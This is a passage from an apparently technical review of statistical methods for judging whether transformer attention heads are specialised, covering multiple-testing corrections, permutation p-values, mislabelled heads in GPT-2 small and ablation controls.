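In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed instead controlling the expected share of false detections among all detections. Their procedure finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × q/m, where q is the tolerated share and m is the number of tests, and accepts the i results with the smallest p-values. They applied it to 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments. At the 5% level, the Bonferroni correction supported three differences, and their procedure added a fourth, the reduction in deaths, which had a p-value of 0.0095.

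For 144 heads, suppose the six smallest p-values are those below and all the others exceed their limits:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit (q = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00002 | 0.000347 | 0.000347 | 0.00035 |
| 2 | 0.00020 | 0.000347 | 0.000350 | 0.00069 |
| 3 | 0.00035 | 0.000347 | 0.000352 | 0.00104 |
| 4 | 0.00060 | 0.000347 | 0.000355 | 0.00139 |
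| 5 | 0.00160 | 0.000347 | 0.000357 | 0.00174 |
| 6 | 0.00400 | 0.000347 | 0.000360 | 0.00208 |

Bonferroni detects two heads, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg five.

The looser limits suit a screen, where every head that passes gets a further test and a few false leads only waste time. They are a poor basis for a claim about one head. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* makes this point about brain maps, where controlling the false discovery rate limits the share of detections that are false but doesn't establish that any particular location is significant.

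Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof also assumes independent tests, and heads that read the same prompts aren't independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli's later version of the procedure allows any dependence, but its p-value limits for 144 heads are about 5.6 times stricter.

Correcting for multiple tests does not make up for a null hypothesis that is too easy to reject. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) compared heads on 30 prompts that asked for facts and 30 that required reasoning. Even with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at q = 0.01, it classified 583 heads, 74% of the model's total, as specialised. If the tests were valid, we would expect only about six of these to be false positives. But the null hypothesis was that a head behaves the same way on both sets of prompts. Some of the reasoning prompts were translation puzzles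 in unfamiliar languages, so a head could differ between the sets because of vocabulary or format.

### The largest score in each shuffle

Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when heads behave alike. If the 144 heads fell into 36 groups of four, and heads in the same group always had identical scores, there would be only 36 separate tests. Each head could then use a limit of 0.05/36, or 0.0014, instead of 0.00035.

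The maximum-statistic method adjusts for such correlations without anyone having to measure them. A false detection occurs somewhere among null heads exactly when the largest of their scores exceeds the threshold, so we need only the null distribution of that maximum:

1. Shuffle the data once, in the same way for every head.
2. Compute all 144 scores and record the largest.
3. Repeat, for example 999 times, and add the largest score from the unshuffled data to the list.
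4. Set the threshold at the 51st largest of the 1,000 recorded values. Any head whose real score exceeds it passes at the 5% level.

Step 4 follows the rule in *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling*. A head's corrected p-value is the share of recorded maxima at least as large as its real score. Brain-imaging researchers often test many thousands of locations at once and have used this approach for decades. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is a primer on it.

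The shuffle must be the same for every head to preserve the correlations between heads. For the running example, we could move the target to a random position in each prompt and score all 144 heads there.

The scores also need to be on the same scale for every head, and lift is not. Suppose half the heads have σ = 0.5 and half have σ = 2. Nearly all the maxima would come from the heads with σ = 2, which would raise the threshold to a mean lift of about 9. A head with σ = 0.5 and a mean lift of 1.5 would fall below the threshold, even though 1.5 is more than six standard errors above 1 for that head. The average t statistic on log weights is a better score because its null distribution is nearly the same for every head.

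Another option, the Westfall–Young method, is to convert each head's score to a p-value and record the smallest p-value in each shuffle. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) proves that when there are very many tests, few real effects and dependence only within small blocks, the method's threshold approaches the best that any single-threshold method could achieve at the same family-wise error rate.

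P-values from shuffles can take only discrete values, though, as *Permutation inference for the general linear model* also notes. With 999 shuffles, no head can have a p-value below 0.001. At least one of 144 independent null heads reaches that minimum about 13% of the time, so even a head with a perfect score would have a corrected p-value of about 0.13. Using the maximum of a well-scaled statistic across heads avoids this problem.

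| Method | Guarantee | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Family-wise error rate, under any dependence | A quick check, or a handful of planned tests |
| Holm | The same | Final claims when only p-values are available |
| Maximum statistic | The same, if the shuffles reproduce the null | Final claims about heads scored on the same prompts |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false detections | Screening heads for a further test |

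### Counting shuffles

If b of B random shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the obvious estimate of the p-value is b/B. Phipson and Smyth show that this makes the test too lenient. Under the null hypothesis, the real score is equally likely to take any place among the B + 1 scores, so the probability that at most b shuffles match or beat it is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which this formula is exact. One way to understand the formula is that it counts the unshuffled data as one of the arrangements. When the random shuffles can repeat, the formula gives a value slightly larger than the exact one, so it is still safe to use.

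The difference matters a lot when there are many tests, though hardly at all for one test at the 5% level. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had an effect, about 30 would have b = 0, and b/B would give them p-values of exactly zero, which pass any correction for multiple testing. With 144 null heads and 100 shuffles each, we would expect 1.4 heads to have a p-value of zero.

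The smallest p-value the correct formula can give is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/144 for 144 heads therefore requires at least 2,879 shuffles, and the same correction for 864 tests requires at least 17,279. Davarmanesh and colleagues used 500 shuffles, which can give a p-value as low as 0.002. This is low enough for their level of 0.01 per head, but not for a Bonferroni correction over 144 heads.

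With 2,879 shuffles, a head passes only if none of them matches its real score. A head whose true p-value is 0.0001 would fail about a quarter of the time. With 28,799 shuffles, up to nine shuffles may match the real score, and the same head would almost always pass.

More shuffles can't help if there are too few distinct arrangements. A prompt with a 200-token row has only 200 circular shifts, but shifting two such prompts independently gives 40,000 combinations.

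### Choices made after seeing the scores

It is easy to count heads and roles, but harder to count the cut-offs, metrics and exclusions that a researcher tried or would have tried if the first results had looked different.

*Borrowed Geometry* is unusual in measuring this effect. It used shuffles to estimate the probability that its four selected heads would all be among the top 38 for copying text by chance. That probability was 0.0013 with the cut-off fixed at 38, and 0.0037 when each shuffle could use the best of three cut-offs (30, 38 or 50). It rose to 0.0133, about ten times the first value, when each shuffle could also use the best of three attention scores.

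Counting explains most of this increase. Heads in the top 30 are also in the top 50, so choosing among the three cut-offs amounts to using 50. The probability that all four heads fall in the top 50 is 0.0042, and choosing among three scores can at most triple it, to about 0.0126. By the same reasoning, choosing among three scores at the original cut-off should have raised the probability from 0.0013 to nearly 0.004, but the study reports no change, which is hard to reconcile with the combined result.

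The position of the cut-off can matter even more. The four heads ranked 4th, 19th, 29th and 31st. A cut-off of 30 includes only three of them and gives a probability of 0.012, while a cut-off of 31 includes all four and lowers the probability to 0.00057. The study reports a cut-off fixed in advance at 1.5 times the average score. Without such a rule, a reader could reasonably suspect that someone had chosen the cut-off to include the head ranked 31st.

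The shuffles also don't account for the choice of heads. The experiments that switched heads off singled out five, and the fifth ranked 114th for copying. The probability that at least four of five heads fall within the top 38 by chance is 0.006, which is the fairer starting point. If the search over scores and cut-offs also raised this probability tenfold, it would be about 0.06.

### A wide gap between the groups

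Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) argue in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* that the exact threshold doesn't matter when scores fall into two groups that are far apart. They studied a model that divides an image into patches and treats them like tokens. One of its 144 heads often attended to the text that hospitals stamp in the corner of chest X-rays. For each of 200 images, they divided the head's mean attention on nine corner patches by its mean attention on 36 central ones, and called the behaviour spurious if the ratio exceeded 2. The ratio averaged 57.5 in the 123 images above that threshold and 0.77 in the other 77. They conclude that any cut-off from 2 to 10 would give the same groups.

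If no images fall between 2 and 10, they are right that the choice of cut-off doesn't affect the labels. But the two averages aren't evidence of that, because the cut-off of 2 created the groups. Splitting any widely spread set of numbers at 2 gives two groups that don't overlap, and a significance test between them will give a tiny p-value.

A distribution with no gap can produce almost the same averages. Suppose the ratio has a median of 3.7 and its natural logarithm follows a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.1. Then 61.5% of images would exceed 2, as in the study, and the group averages would be about 57 and 0.72. Yet about 59 of the 200 images would lie between 2 and 10 and could change groups. The real data don't follow this curve exactly, since the largest observed ratio was 311 and the curve would typically give a maximum of about 1,200. Some indirect evidence also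 supports a gap. After the researchers trained the whole model further on X-rays, 121 of the 123 spurious images kept their label, which suggests that few of them were close to 2. The number of images between 2 and 10 would be the most direct evidence.

Even from a real gap, we couldn't tell how a head that doesn't respond to the text would behave. A ratio can be large because the corner gets a lot of attention or because the centre gets very little. In the spurious images, each corner patch received an average weight of 0.0164, only 3.2 times the uniform baseline of 0.0051, so much of the ratio of 57.5 comes from the low attention to the centre.

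A gap also doesn't show what caused it, since the two groups of images may differ in more than the stamped text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi got better evidence by editing the images. When they replaced the corner text with realistic tissue texture, attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. This test compares each image with its edited version, so it doesn't depend on the gap or the cut-off.

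### Confirmation on new prompts

When a study picks the highest-scoring of many heads, part of that head's score is usually luck. At σ = 1, the highest mean lift among 144 null heads over 50 prompts is typically about 1.7, but the same head would average 1 on new prompts. The study should therefore report the lift on new prompts as its estimate of the head's preference.

The second test needs a correction only for the heads that advance to it. If five heads advance, each needs a p-value below 0.01. With σ = 1 and 50 new prompts, that means a mean lift of about 1.6 instead of 2.0. This lower threshold is valid only if the researcher keeps the target, statistic and null unchanged.

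Cross-validation is a weaker check if its folds share data. Fartale and colleagues called a head consistent if it kept its classification in at least four of five folds. If each fold leaves out a different fifth of the prompts, any two folds have three-quarters of their data in common, so a chance pattern in the sample can easily appear in both.

New prompts are most useful when they differ from the first set in length, template and subject. Even then, they can't reveal a slight accidental preference built into the head, so the researcher should also score the invented roles on them.

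## How have heads been labelled specialised by mistake?

Researchers mislabel heads when they mistake noise for a preference, give a real preference the wrong name, or treat a preference as general when it is specific to one training run or set of texts. Thresholds guard only against noise, such as the outliers that inflated average lifts in Pande and colleagues' study of BERT. Using more prompts or stricter corrections doesn't fix a wrong name, because the preference is real.

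### A head that passed every test

The clearest case of mislabelling comes from GPT-2 small. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, looked for heads that detect whether the current token has appeared before. The search was inspired by the Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a stored set. A Bloom filter never misses a stored item, but it sometimes reports a new item as stored, more often as it fills up.

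Balogh wrote 100 sentences in three versions. One version repeats a word, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". Another has no repeated content word, and the third replaces the second "doctor" with "physician". A head counted as a detector if it met three criteria:

- Its mean weight from a repeated token to the first occurrence was more than 3 times its mean weight from a non-repeated token to a random earlier position.
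- Its weight on the first occurrence fell below 0.01 in fewer than 10% of cases.
- Its mean weight on the first occurrence was above 0.05.

Four of the 144 heads passed. L3H0 means head 0 in layer 3, with both numbers starting from 0.

| Head | Mean weight on first occurrence | Mean weight on a random earlier position | Ratio | Weight on a synonym, relative to a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 0.478 | 0.003 | 146 | 0.08 |
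| L0H5 | 0.452 | 0.006 | 74 | 0.01 |
| L1H11 | 0.478 | 0.009 | 53 | 0.29 |
| L3H0 | 0.277 | 0.005 | 51 | 0.25 |

Noise can't explain these ratios. L3H0 had a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰, while the Bonferroni limit for 144 heads is 0.00035. The fifth-highest ratio was only 2.7, so the exact cut-off hardly mattered. The preference also held in 761 Wikipedia passages, where L3H0 had a ratio of 15 and the control heads averaged 0.6.

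Balogh also tested the four heads as a group, but those tests would have given significant results even on noise, because the four heads have the four highest ratios in the model. A rank test gave p < 10⁻⁷, and none of 10,000 randomly chosen groups of four matched the group's mean ratio. There are about 17 million ways to choose four heads from 144, so any top four gives a rank-test p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, whatever the scores measure.

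### The same head at a fixed length

A detector should also ignore tokens that haven't appeared before. Balogh measured how often each head responded to such tokens as the context filled up with distinct ones. For a Bloom filter, the rate of false responses is approximately

p = (1 − exp(−kn/m))^k

where n is the number of stored items, m is the number of bits and k is the number of bits that each item sets. In the first version of the experiment, L3H0 followed this curve closely (R² = 0.99) with a fitted m of 59, temptingly near the 64 components in each of the head's keys. However, contexts with more distinct tokens were also longer.

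Balogh therefore repeated the experiment with every sequence fixed at 200 tokens. Each sequence had a prefix with 5 to 180 distinct tokens, five novel probe tokens, and padding in the remaining places. These are the shares of novel tokens that triggered a response:

| Distinct tokens in prefix | L0H1 | L0H5 | L1H11 | L3H0 | Control heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
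| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

L3H0 responded to every novel token, exactly as the three control heads did. Balogh reclassified it as a general prefix-attention head and kept the label for the other three heads labelled as detectors.

The evidence for L0H1 and L0H5 is strong, since they respond to repeats and almost never to novel tokens. L1H11 differs clearly from the control heads only when the prefix has five distinct tokens. Balogh reports that L1H11 fits the Bloom filter formula with R² = 1.0, but this is weak evidence for that particular formula because it has two adjustable parameters and only two of the five data points are below 100%. Balogh concedes that five points limit any comparison of models.

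The three surviving heads weren't new discoveries either. Balogh acknowledges that they rank first, second and fourth in GPT-2 small on a standard score for duplicate-token heads, while L3H0 ranks 50th. They also do more than detect repeats. When Balogh replaced the outputs of all four original candidates with their averages, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose 9.3% on sentences with repeats and 13.0% on sentences without.

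Balogh attributes L3H0's original curve to sequence length, but a second control gives reason to doubt that explanation. With 50 distinct tokens, L3H0 responded to 100% of novel tokens at every length from 55 to 200, compared with only about 69% in the original curve. If those original sequences were also about 55 tokens long, the results differ under nearly the same conditions, so something other than length must have changed.

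### Could an attention sink have caused the response?

In a related test, Balogh counts a response when the total attention to the prefix exceeds 0.1. If the fixed-length experiment used the same criterion, an attention sink inside the prefix alone could meet it. This is an inference, because Balogh doesn't report the weights on individual tokens or say whether the prefix includes the sequence's first token.

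The sink would easily be large enough. The first token received an average weight of 0.40 in one of the GPT-2 small studies described earlier and 0.56 in the other. Any head with a sink of that size in the prefix would appear to respond to every novel token. Balogh found the related test's results stable for thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2, but a sink of 0.4 exceeds all of those.

The heads' layers fit this explanation. Xu found that heads attending mainly to the first token are widespread in language models with over 100 million parameters but absent from the first two layers of every model tested. Balogh's three surviving heads are in those two layers, while L3H0 is in layer 3 and the controls are in layers 5–7. The experiment may therefore have separated heads without a sink from heads with one. Using control heads from layers 0 and 1 would help test this, as would leaving the first token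 out of the total and rescaling the other weights.

The position of the padding also affects whether a 100% response rate is informative. If the padding came after the probe tokens, the causal mask would hide it from them, and the rows would still vary in length. With five distinct tokens in the prefix, uniform attention from the first probe would then give the prefix 5/6 of the weight, so a 100% response rate would be trivial. If the padding came before the probes, uniform attention would give the prefix only about 5/200, or 0.025, which is below the threshold, so the same rate would be informative.

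L3H0's new name also leaves much unexplained. A head that spread its attention evenly over everything before the query would give a repeated word about as much weight as any other earlier word, so its ratio would be near 1. In the example sentence, seven tokens precede the second "doctor". If a non-repeated word in that position gave each of them L3H0's baseline weight of 0.005, they would receive only 0.035 in total, which is too little to call broad attention to the prefix. The numbers would make more sense if L3H0 attended mostly to the first token when it found no match, and if the baseline excluded that token.

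In another of Balogh's experiments, the share of probe words that triggered L3H0 fell from 59% when their cosine similarity to an earlier word was 0.9 to zero when it was 0.4. So L3H0 probably does favour repeated and similar words in ordinary sentences, but it isn't a clean detector because its attention to the prefix stays high when nothing matches. The original baseline couldn't show this because it measured the weight on one random earlier position, not the total weight on all of them.

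### Why a random network didn't catch the mistake

Balogh also applied the three criteria to a randomly initialised copy of the model and found no detectors. This supports the claim that training produced the behaviour, but it could not have shown that L3H0 was mislabelled. L3H0's preference for repeated words also came from training, so an untrained model would lack it whether or not the label was correct.

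An untrained model was very unlikely to pass anyway. In the example sentence, the second "doctor" can attend to eight tokens, so uniform attention would give the first "doctor" a weight of 0.125, which is enough to meet two of the three criteria. The third requires a ratio above 3, which means a logit advantage of about 1.1. That is more than three times the σ of 0.307 that we estimated for an untrained GPT-2 small, and the advantage would have to hold on average across 100 sentences.

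Untrained attention also appears nearly uniform in transformers that generate video. In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) scored how heads spread their attention over 16 frames, from 0 for uniform attention to 1 when all the weight falls on one frame. Before training, the highest score in the first block of a 760-million-parameter model was about 0.013, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.27 under the approximation for small logit spreads. After 1,000 training steps, the highest score was 0.424.

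Random networks produce many more false findings with other interpretability methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment with probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomly initialised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies.

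Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can try to interpret. In many settings, features from random and trained transformers received similar interpretability scores.

A probe can still find information about the input words after they pass through random layers. But a random network's attention is nearly uniform, which can't be mistaken for a strong preference, so comparison with a random network is a harder test for a probe than for a head label.

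None of these studies measures how often researchers mislabel heads in general. Balogh withdrew one label out of four, but four heads from one model are too few to estimate the general rate. Balogh counts 3 detectors in GPT-2 medium, 27 in GPT-2 large and 4 in Pythia-160M, but reports the fixed-length control only for GPT-2 small, so some of the heads in the other three models could have the same problem as L3H0.

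### Scoring heads on wrong answers

An older way to catch a mislabelled head is to test it on examples where it should fail. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* for heads that supposedly track grammar in BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. They were concerned that a head might link a verb to its subject only because the two words often occur together.

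They studied five relations, such as verb and subject. In the simplest of their four scoring methods, a head succeeds if the correct partner is among the three words that it links most strongly to a given word. Ma and colleagues then built two sets of negative examples:

1. Random word substitution puts one word of the pair into the wrong form, such as "introduction" for "introduced", which makes the sentence ungrammatical.
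2. Random label matching leaves the sentence alone but pairs a word with an unrelated one and labels that pair as the relation.

They lowered the ranking of heads that did well on the negative examples, then tested the top five heads on held-out sentences. These are the success rates for BERT with the simplest method, averaged over the five relations:

| Test examples | Heads chosen without controls | Heads chosen with both controls |
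|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 54.0% | 55.0% |
| Correct pairs of words that rarely occur together | 41.4% | 45.2% |
| Pairs with a word in the wrong form | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Unrelated pairs | 18.2% | 10.2% |

Averaged across the four scoring methods, the controls reduced success on the negative examples by 11.7 percentage points in BERT and 12.7 in RoBERTa. Some reduction was expected, because the controls select against heads that succeed on these examples. The rare pairs are a more independent check, and success on them rose by an average of 9.2 points in BERT and 4.1 in RoBERTa, although half of the BERT gain came from one method, which improved by 18 points.

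Unrelated word pairs are more convincing negative examples than ungrammatical ones because they have no relation for a head to follow. When "introduction" replaces "introduced", a reader can still tell who did the introducing, so a head that links the two words may be following the relation despite the bad grammar. In a 25-word sentence, a random guess would put the labelled partner in the top three about 12% of the time. The original heads' rate of 18.2% was therefore somewhat above chance, and the controls removed the excess without reducing success on correct pairs.

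For L3H0, the equivalent negative example was a novel token. Both studies revealed the mislabelling by testing whether the head did something its label implied it should not do.

### Preferences that change in a second training run

A label that is correct for one trained model can be wrong for another. Ha and colleagues tested this by training the same video model with different random seeds. They applied two criteria to find heads whose attention became more concentrated during training. The first compared a straight trend in the concentration score with one that bends, using 20,000 simulated histories as the null and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at q = 0.05. The second required the score to rise by more than 0.1.

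Nearly all the selection came from requiring a large enough rise. In Run A of the 760-million-parameter model, 232 of 448 heads passed the significance test, 28 had a large enough rise, and 16 met both conditions. Ha and colleagues suspect that the significance test rejects the null hypothesis too often, partly because it treats unevenly spaced checkpoints as if they were evenly spaced. They therefore rely on the size of the rise and on repetition across runs.

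| Finding in the 760-million-parameter model | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, out of 448 | 16 | 23 |
| Selected heads in the first block, out of 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Heads attending mainly to their own frame | 6 of 13 examined | 14 of 21 examined |
| Heads attending mainly to a neighbouring frame | 7 of 13 examined | 6 of 21 examined |
| Main target of head 15 in the first block | Next frame (weight 0.548) | Previous frame (weight 0.428) |

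The types of attention and the concentration of selected heads in the first block recurred, but the individual heads mostly did not. Head 15 reversed direction, although both of its preferences were strong compared with the 0.0625 that uniform attention would give each frame.

The runs share five selected heads, which is close to what chance would produce given how many heads each run selected in each block. All five are in the first block, where each run selected 8 of 16 heads, and two random selections of that size would share four on average (p = 0.31). The overlap looks significant only if the blocks are pooled, which lowers the number expected by chance to 0.82 (p = 0.0007). Outside the first block, the runs share no selected heads, but chance would produce only about 0.3, so this comparison has little power.

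Heads with the same number can have different roles in different training runs, because swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their matrices, wouldn't change what the model computes. A label such as "next-frame head" therefore applies to only one trained model.

The number of selected heads also varied widely between runs. In a model with 1.03 billion parameters, one run had 75 and another had 26, mainly because many heads were close to the required rise of 0.1. Ha and colleagues had settled on the rule after seeing the 760-million-parameter runs, so those runs couldn't confirm it. They then applied it unchanged to the larger model, where the selected heads again clustered in the first block.

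*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared previous-token heads across different seeds of Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints. Like the modifier heads described earlier, these heads appeared at consistent times in training but in different places. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads in the middle layers varied most between training runs, and that they varied more in deeper models. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads considerably more stable.

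### Preferences that change with the text

The choice of text can also change which heads look specialised in the same model. Ma and colleagues divided their sentences by length, number of clauses and distance between the related words, then ranked all 144 heads on each subset. Without controls, the rank correlations between subsets were only 0.22 to 0.38, so a head that ranked near the top on short sentences could rank far lower on long ones. With both controls, the correlations rose to between 0.75 and 0.96, though part of that gain could be automatic if every ranking used the same control scores.

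*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* gives a more extreme example. It applied one selection procedure under several data conditions. The procedure selected one head under the FRONT condition and 12 others under BACK. Each selection was identical across five random seeds, so repeating either experiment with a new seed would have made its selection look reliable without revealing that it depended on the data condition.

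## Does a head that passes the threshold do anything?

A head can pass the corrected threshold, keep its score on new prompts and, unlike L3H0, fit its label, yet have no effect on the model's predictions. A p-value for the attention weight supports the claim that the weight exceeds its null, but not that the excess is large or that the head affects the output.

### Significant but tiny

With enough prompts, any constant excess over uniform attention becomes statistically significant. At σ = 1, the standard error of the mean lift over N independent prompts is about 1.31/√N. A head with a mean lift of 1.05 passes the 5% test after about 2,000 prompts if the researcher chose it in advance, and after about 8,500 if it is one of 144 heads tested. In a 1,000-token row, this head gives the target an average weight of 0.00105, compared with 0.001 under uniform attention.

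With 8,500 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the lift runs from about 1.02 to 1.08, so the data rule out a lift of 1 but also one as large as 1.1.

The remedy is to choose a minimum lift before seeing any scores and test against that instead of 1, as Pande and colleagues did with τ. Testing invented roles gives a defensible minimum. If a head often reaches a lift of 1.3 at arbitrary distances, the same lift on the ninth token back isn't enough to assign it a role. It makes sense to set a minimum share of attention too, because a lift of 5 is half the attention in a ten-token row but only 0.5% of it in a 1,000-token row.

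### Large weights, small outputs

A large share of attention doesn't guarantee a large output, because the output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which can be near zero or cancel. In the row for "down", "The" has a weight of 0.579, "sat" 0.213 and "cat" 0.078. Suppose for simplicity that each value is a single number. If "The" has a value of 0.01 and "cat" a value of 2, "cat" adds 27 times as much to the output despite having about a seventh of the weight. If "The" has a value of 1 and "sat" a value of −2.72, their contributions cancel. If all four tokens had the same value, the output would equal that value whatever the weights were.

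Near-zero values are common at attention sinks, so earlier work called a head dormant if it attended mostly to the first token. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that a head can also produce almost nothing by attending to several tokens with small values. They compared 12 scores for finding inactive heads. Six measure the following, and the other six divide each of these by its average over the heads in the same layer:

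- the average weight on the first token
- the average entropy of the rows, which is low when a few tokens get most of the weight
- the length of the first token's value vector
- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of its output over all tokens

For each input, they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero while the model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They then found the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. These are some of the results from 14 models:

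| Model | Heads zeroed, using average first-token weight | Heads zeroed, using the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The average output length relative to the layer was most often the best score, ranking first in eight models. The comparison somewhat favors the other scores, because it picks the best of 11 separately for each model on the same benchmark. That could explain a small advantage, but is unlikely to explain the gap in OLMo-2.

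The 12% figure applies to heads that a model can do without on MMLU, and the set of heads changes with every input. A head that isn't needed to answer multiple-choice questions may still matter for writing code. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite earlier work on Llama-2-7B in which how much removing a head hurt performance depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub.

The first-token score was also less stable across datasets. The threshold that selected 15% of heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct was 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning. For the relative output length, the thresholds were 0.457 and 0.435. Row length may explain part of the first-token difference. The PIQA prompts would be short if they had no worked examples, as in the paper's other PIQA tests, and uniform attention alone gives the first token an average weight of 0.13 in a 30-token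 text.

### Scoring what a head writes

The length of a head's output vector doesn't show whether it pushes the model towards the right answer. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) measure that push directly with a score called LOCOS. They tested it on NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant statement, the "needle", in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The question shares little wording with the needle, so a head might have to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write something that makes the name "Yuki" more likely.

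The score takes three steps:

1. For each token, multiply its attention weight by the amount that its value vector, after the head's output matrix, adds to the logit of the correct answer.
2. Add up these contributions over the needle.
3. Subtract the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text.

In one illustration, a head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but contributes nothing to "Yuki", while another head gives it a weight of 0.08 and contributes 1.3. A score based on weights alone would rank the first head higher.

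The third step applies the reasoning behind lift to contributions instead of weights. In another invented example, 12 needle tokens contribute 4.7 and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. On average, 12 of those other tokens contribute 0.23. Subtracting this from 4.7 gives the head a score of about 4.5, even though over 90% of its contribution to the answer comes from outside the needle.

To test the selected heads, Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query with that head's average query, so that its attention no longer depended on the query token. They then scored the model's answers on 800 new trials with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer. The results for Qwen3-8B are:

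| Heads disabled | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| Random heads, at every number tested up to 50 | 0.358–0.402 |
| 50 heads whose strongest attention falls on the answer token in literal retrieval | 0.292 |
| 50 heads with the most attention on the needle relative to the rest of the text | 0.148 |
| 50 heads with the highest LOCOS scores | 0.000 |

The 0.292 result came from the strongest existing detector tested, which requires the attended token to match the generated one. That rarely happens in NoLiMa. The score in the next row uses only attention weights but makes the same needle-to-text comparison as LOCOS, and it closes about half of the remaining gap. Part of the improvement over the older detector therefore comes from a better comparison, and part from measuring the heads' outputs. In Gemma-3-27B, the attention-only score did better than LOCOS. Disabling its top 20 heads left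 a ROUGE-L of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

Disabling heads chosen for pushing towards the answer will naturally reduce the answer's logit, so the test could be circular. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they say contribute just as strongly but mainly from outside the needle. ROUGE-L stayed close to the result for random heads, which is good evidence that it matters where the contribution comes from. It is less certain that the two groups contribute equally strongly, because the positive scores have a much longer tail than the negative ones.

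The collapse to zero also shows only the combined effect of 50 heads. Gema and colleagues tested heads one at a time in Qwen3-8B by restoring each head's normal activity in a run without a usable needle. Only two of the ten most effective heads were among the top ten for LOCOS. They therefore describe the selected heads as mattering collectively.

### Ablation needs a null too

Ablating a head (switching it off) tests the third claim, but ablating an ordinary head also has an effect. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to increase in-context learning, the model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They suggest that the damaged model got worse at ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for in-context learning to improve. Removing several heads also tends to do more damage than removing one, so selected heads should be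 compared with an equal number of other heads. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, compares selected heads with random ones at every set size up to half the model.

Huang (2026) ran a version of this test on GPT-2 small in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*. Each prompt listed four words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to predict the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to find the five heads whose individual removal most reduced the log-probability of the correct word, and another 100 to measure their effects. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the selected five.

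| Heads | Average drop in log-probability | Middle 90% of control sets |
|---|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 | |
| Random sets | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Sets from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A drop of 0.412 reduces the correct word's probability by about a third. No control set produced as large a drop, so p = 0.001 for both comparisons, the lowest value that 1,000 draws allow.

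Removing the heads also hurt predictions on simple addition, by 0.273, about two-thirds as much as it hurt copying, so this doesn't show that the heads specialise in copying. The difference between the two tasks was only weakly distinguishable from the difference when random heads were removed (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a larger rerun with 500 examples (p = 0.274). Addition was a difficult control, though, because GPT-2 small got every answer wrong even with all its heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, removing the selected heads did affect copying more specifically (p = 0.001).

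Three of the five heads are in GPT-2's first layer, where induction is impossible because a token's key doesn't yet contain information about the token before it. So the heads that matter most for a copying task don't necessarily have the expected attention pattern.

I think the comparison with random sets is also easier to pass than it looks. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). With a ranking that stable, the top five will beat random sets in almost any model, because some heads always have larger effects than others. The comparison is more informative if researchers choose the heads by attention weight and then measure their effects, because heads with high attention weights might not have large effects.

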